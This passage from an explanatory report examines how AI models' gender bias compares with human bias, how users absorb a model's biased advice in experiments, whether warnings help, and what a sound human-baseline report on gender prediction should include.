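A model can also do more harm than people even when its average bias is the same as theirs. Suppose that every career adviser in a city wrongly steers 10% of women away from engineering, and that a model does the same. If the advisers' errors are unrelated, a woman who consults three of them has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting the wrong advice every time. If all three advisers pass on the answers of one model that always misjudges the same women, her chance is 10%, because the second and third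 advisers repeat the first one's advice.

Models can come close to this extreme because they give the same answer more often than people do, as they did when labelling German nouns. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also notes that AI judgements tend to be less noisy than human ones. Born and colleagues argue that even modest differences in advice, repeated millions of times by a model, could shift what women and men negotiate for. They didn't measure this effect, and say that doing so would require studies that follow people over time.

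A program's errors may also affect fewer people. In the pronoun study, the two programs made most of their errors on occupations with a very uneven gender split, while people's errors were spread over more occupations. Even if a program like this made only as many errors as people do, it would repeatedly misjudge female mechanics and male nurses.

The example exaggerates the contrast, because people's errors are related to one another. In the Twitter study, most of the nine annotators guessed the wrong gender for some users. Models also differ from one another, as the tenfold range in the salary gaps shows, so consulting two different models has some benefit.

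However, a consistent error is easier to find and correct. A developer can put 80,000 questions to a model and correct it for every user at once, and nobody could do either with human coaches. This advantage depends on someone looking for the error, and a developer who stops testing once the model's average matches people's won't find it.

### How users take on a model's bias

Experiments suggest that people assisted by a model often fail to catch its errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to decide whether images of tissue showed a fictional disease, which depended only on which of two colours covered more of the image. Some participants saw advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for 50 images and wrong for ten, all of which had a particular mix of colours.

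In the second experiment, people with this advice misclassified 35% of those ten images, compared with 6% for people without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, the people who had used it still misclassified 18% of such images, compared with 5% for the others. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% afterwards, even though 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

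That task had nothing to do with gender and had a clear right answer. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested gender bias directly. They had 123 students write a career plan for a fictional graduate, using a biography that existed in a female and a male version. Some students had no AI assistant, some had Llama 3.3 70B with neutral instructions, and some had the same model with instructions to favour stereotypical jobs. A suggested job counted as stereotypical if more than 60% of its US workers shared the graduate's gender:

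| Assistant | Stereotypical jobs, model writing alone | Stereotypical jobs, students' plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% |
| Neutral instructions | 35% | 39% |
| Biased instructions | 74% | 71% |

None of the students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual. In their plans for women, 48% of sentences were about independent or goal-directed behaviour, compared with 63% in plans written without an assistant. In plans for men, the share hardly differed.

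Because the researchers told the model to be biased, the experiment shows that bias can pass to users but not how often ordinary assistants pass it on. It also gives the parity argument some support. In both groups with an assistant, the students' rate ended up close to the model's, so an assistant at 45% might have left the average roughly unchanged. But two groups are too few to be sure, and even if the average stayed the same, different people could be getting the stereotypical advice.

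People can pick up a bias they didn't have before. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of models' opinions on workplace questions, describes an experiment on hiring. Without AI, participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. With recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Expertise may not help much. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment on mental health emergencies in which biased recommendations influenced both experts and non-experts.

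#### Do warnings help?

Laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on people to supervise AI in high-stakes areas, so it matters whether a warning can make users more careful. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the tissue task with a warning that AI systems can be wrong or biased. In one experiment, people who saw the warning reproduced fewer of the AI's errors, both while using the AI and afterwards.

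The next experiment was less encouraging. While the AI was giving advice, people misclassified 32% of the critical images with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% for people who never had the AI. After the researchers switched the AI off, the figures were 15% with the warning, 24% without it and 6% for people who never had the AI. The difference between the two groups that used the AI was not statistically significant, so the warning's benefit is uncertain.

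Merely labelling a statement as AI-generated may have even less effect. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) showed gender-biased statements from Google's autocomplete to Spanish speakers, along with unbiased facts written by people. Telling participants that some of the material was AI-generated didn't change how much they agreed with it.

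#### A baseline that moves

These experiments point to a deeper problem with human parity, because the human baseline can change. If people absorb associations from chatbots, researchers who recruit them will partly measure the chatbots' influence. A model could then pass the parity test because it had made people more biased. Nobody seems to have shown this for gender guesses, but more than a billion people now use AI, and it will become hard to find participants who don't. Ratings from 2003 at least avoid this problem, because no chatbot influenced them.

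### What the human baseline is good for

Human answers are still useful because they show how ambiguous an item is, which a neutral standard can't do. If readers split evenly between "possibly female" and "possibly male" for the market seller, a model that answers "possibly female" has given an ordinary reading of an unclear description. If nearly every reader answers "uncertain" and the model answers "female", the model's behaviour needs explaining. Counting both answers as the same fault would waste effort on the first, which is harmless.

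Human answers can also expose faulty items. If annotators who usually answer "uncertain" agree that one patient is male, they may share a strong stereotype, or the item may contain a leftover cue, such as the masculine word for "widower". Checking such items before testing models would take little effort.

A human baseline is most useful for showing what would happen without the model. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 39% of suggestions from students with the neutral assistant were stereotypical, compared with 45% from students without an assistant. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the neutral assistant increased stereotyping. Without the second group, the 39% might have looked like bias from the assistant. The comparison works because the students came from the same course, did the same task and differed only in the help they had.

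### What a sound report would include

Rules for describing a human baseline already exist in another field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline must explain why they have none.

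A gender prediction study should add the participants' gender, age, country and language, the year of the ratings, and how much the participants use AI. It should also give everyone's answers in full and set them beside more than one standard. Here is how that could look for one item about a nurse. Apart from the share of women among US registered nurses, the numbers are invented:

| | Female | Uncertain | Male |
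|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral standard | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| US registered nurses, 2025 | 87% | | 13% |
| 40 hospital doctors | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| 40 online workers | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Model, 10 wordings with 4 runs each | 95% | 5% | 0% |

The model's most common answer matches that of the online workers and the real majority. However, the model almost never answers "uncertain", while most of the doctors do, and this difference matters more than the match if the model is meant to assist doctors.

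For items about real people, the report should also give separate error rates for women, men and non-binary people, and show whether the model repeatedly misjudges the same individuals. If people will use the model as an assistant, the study needs to compare a group that works with it to a group that works without it. This is the most direct test of whether using the model makes results worse.
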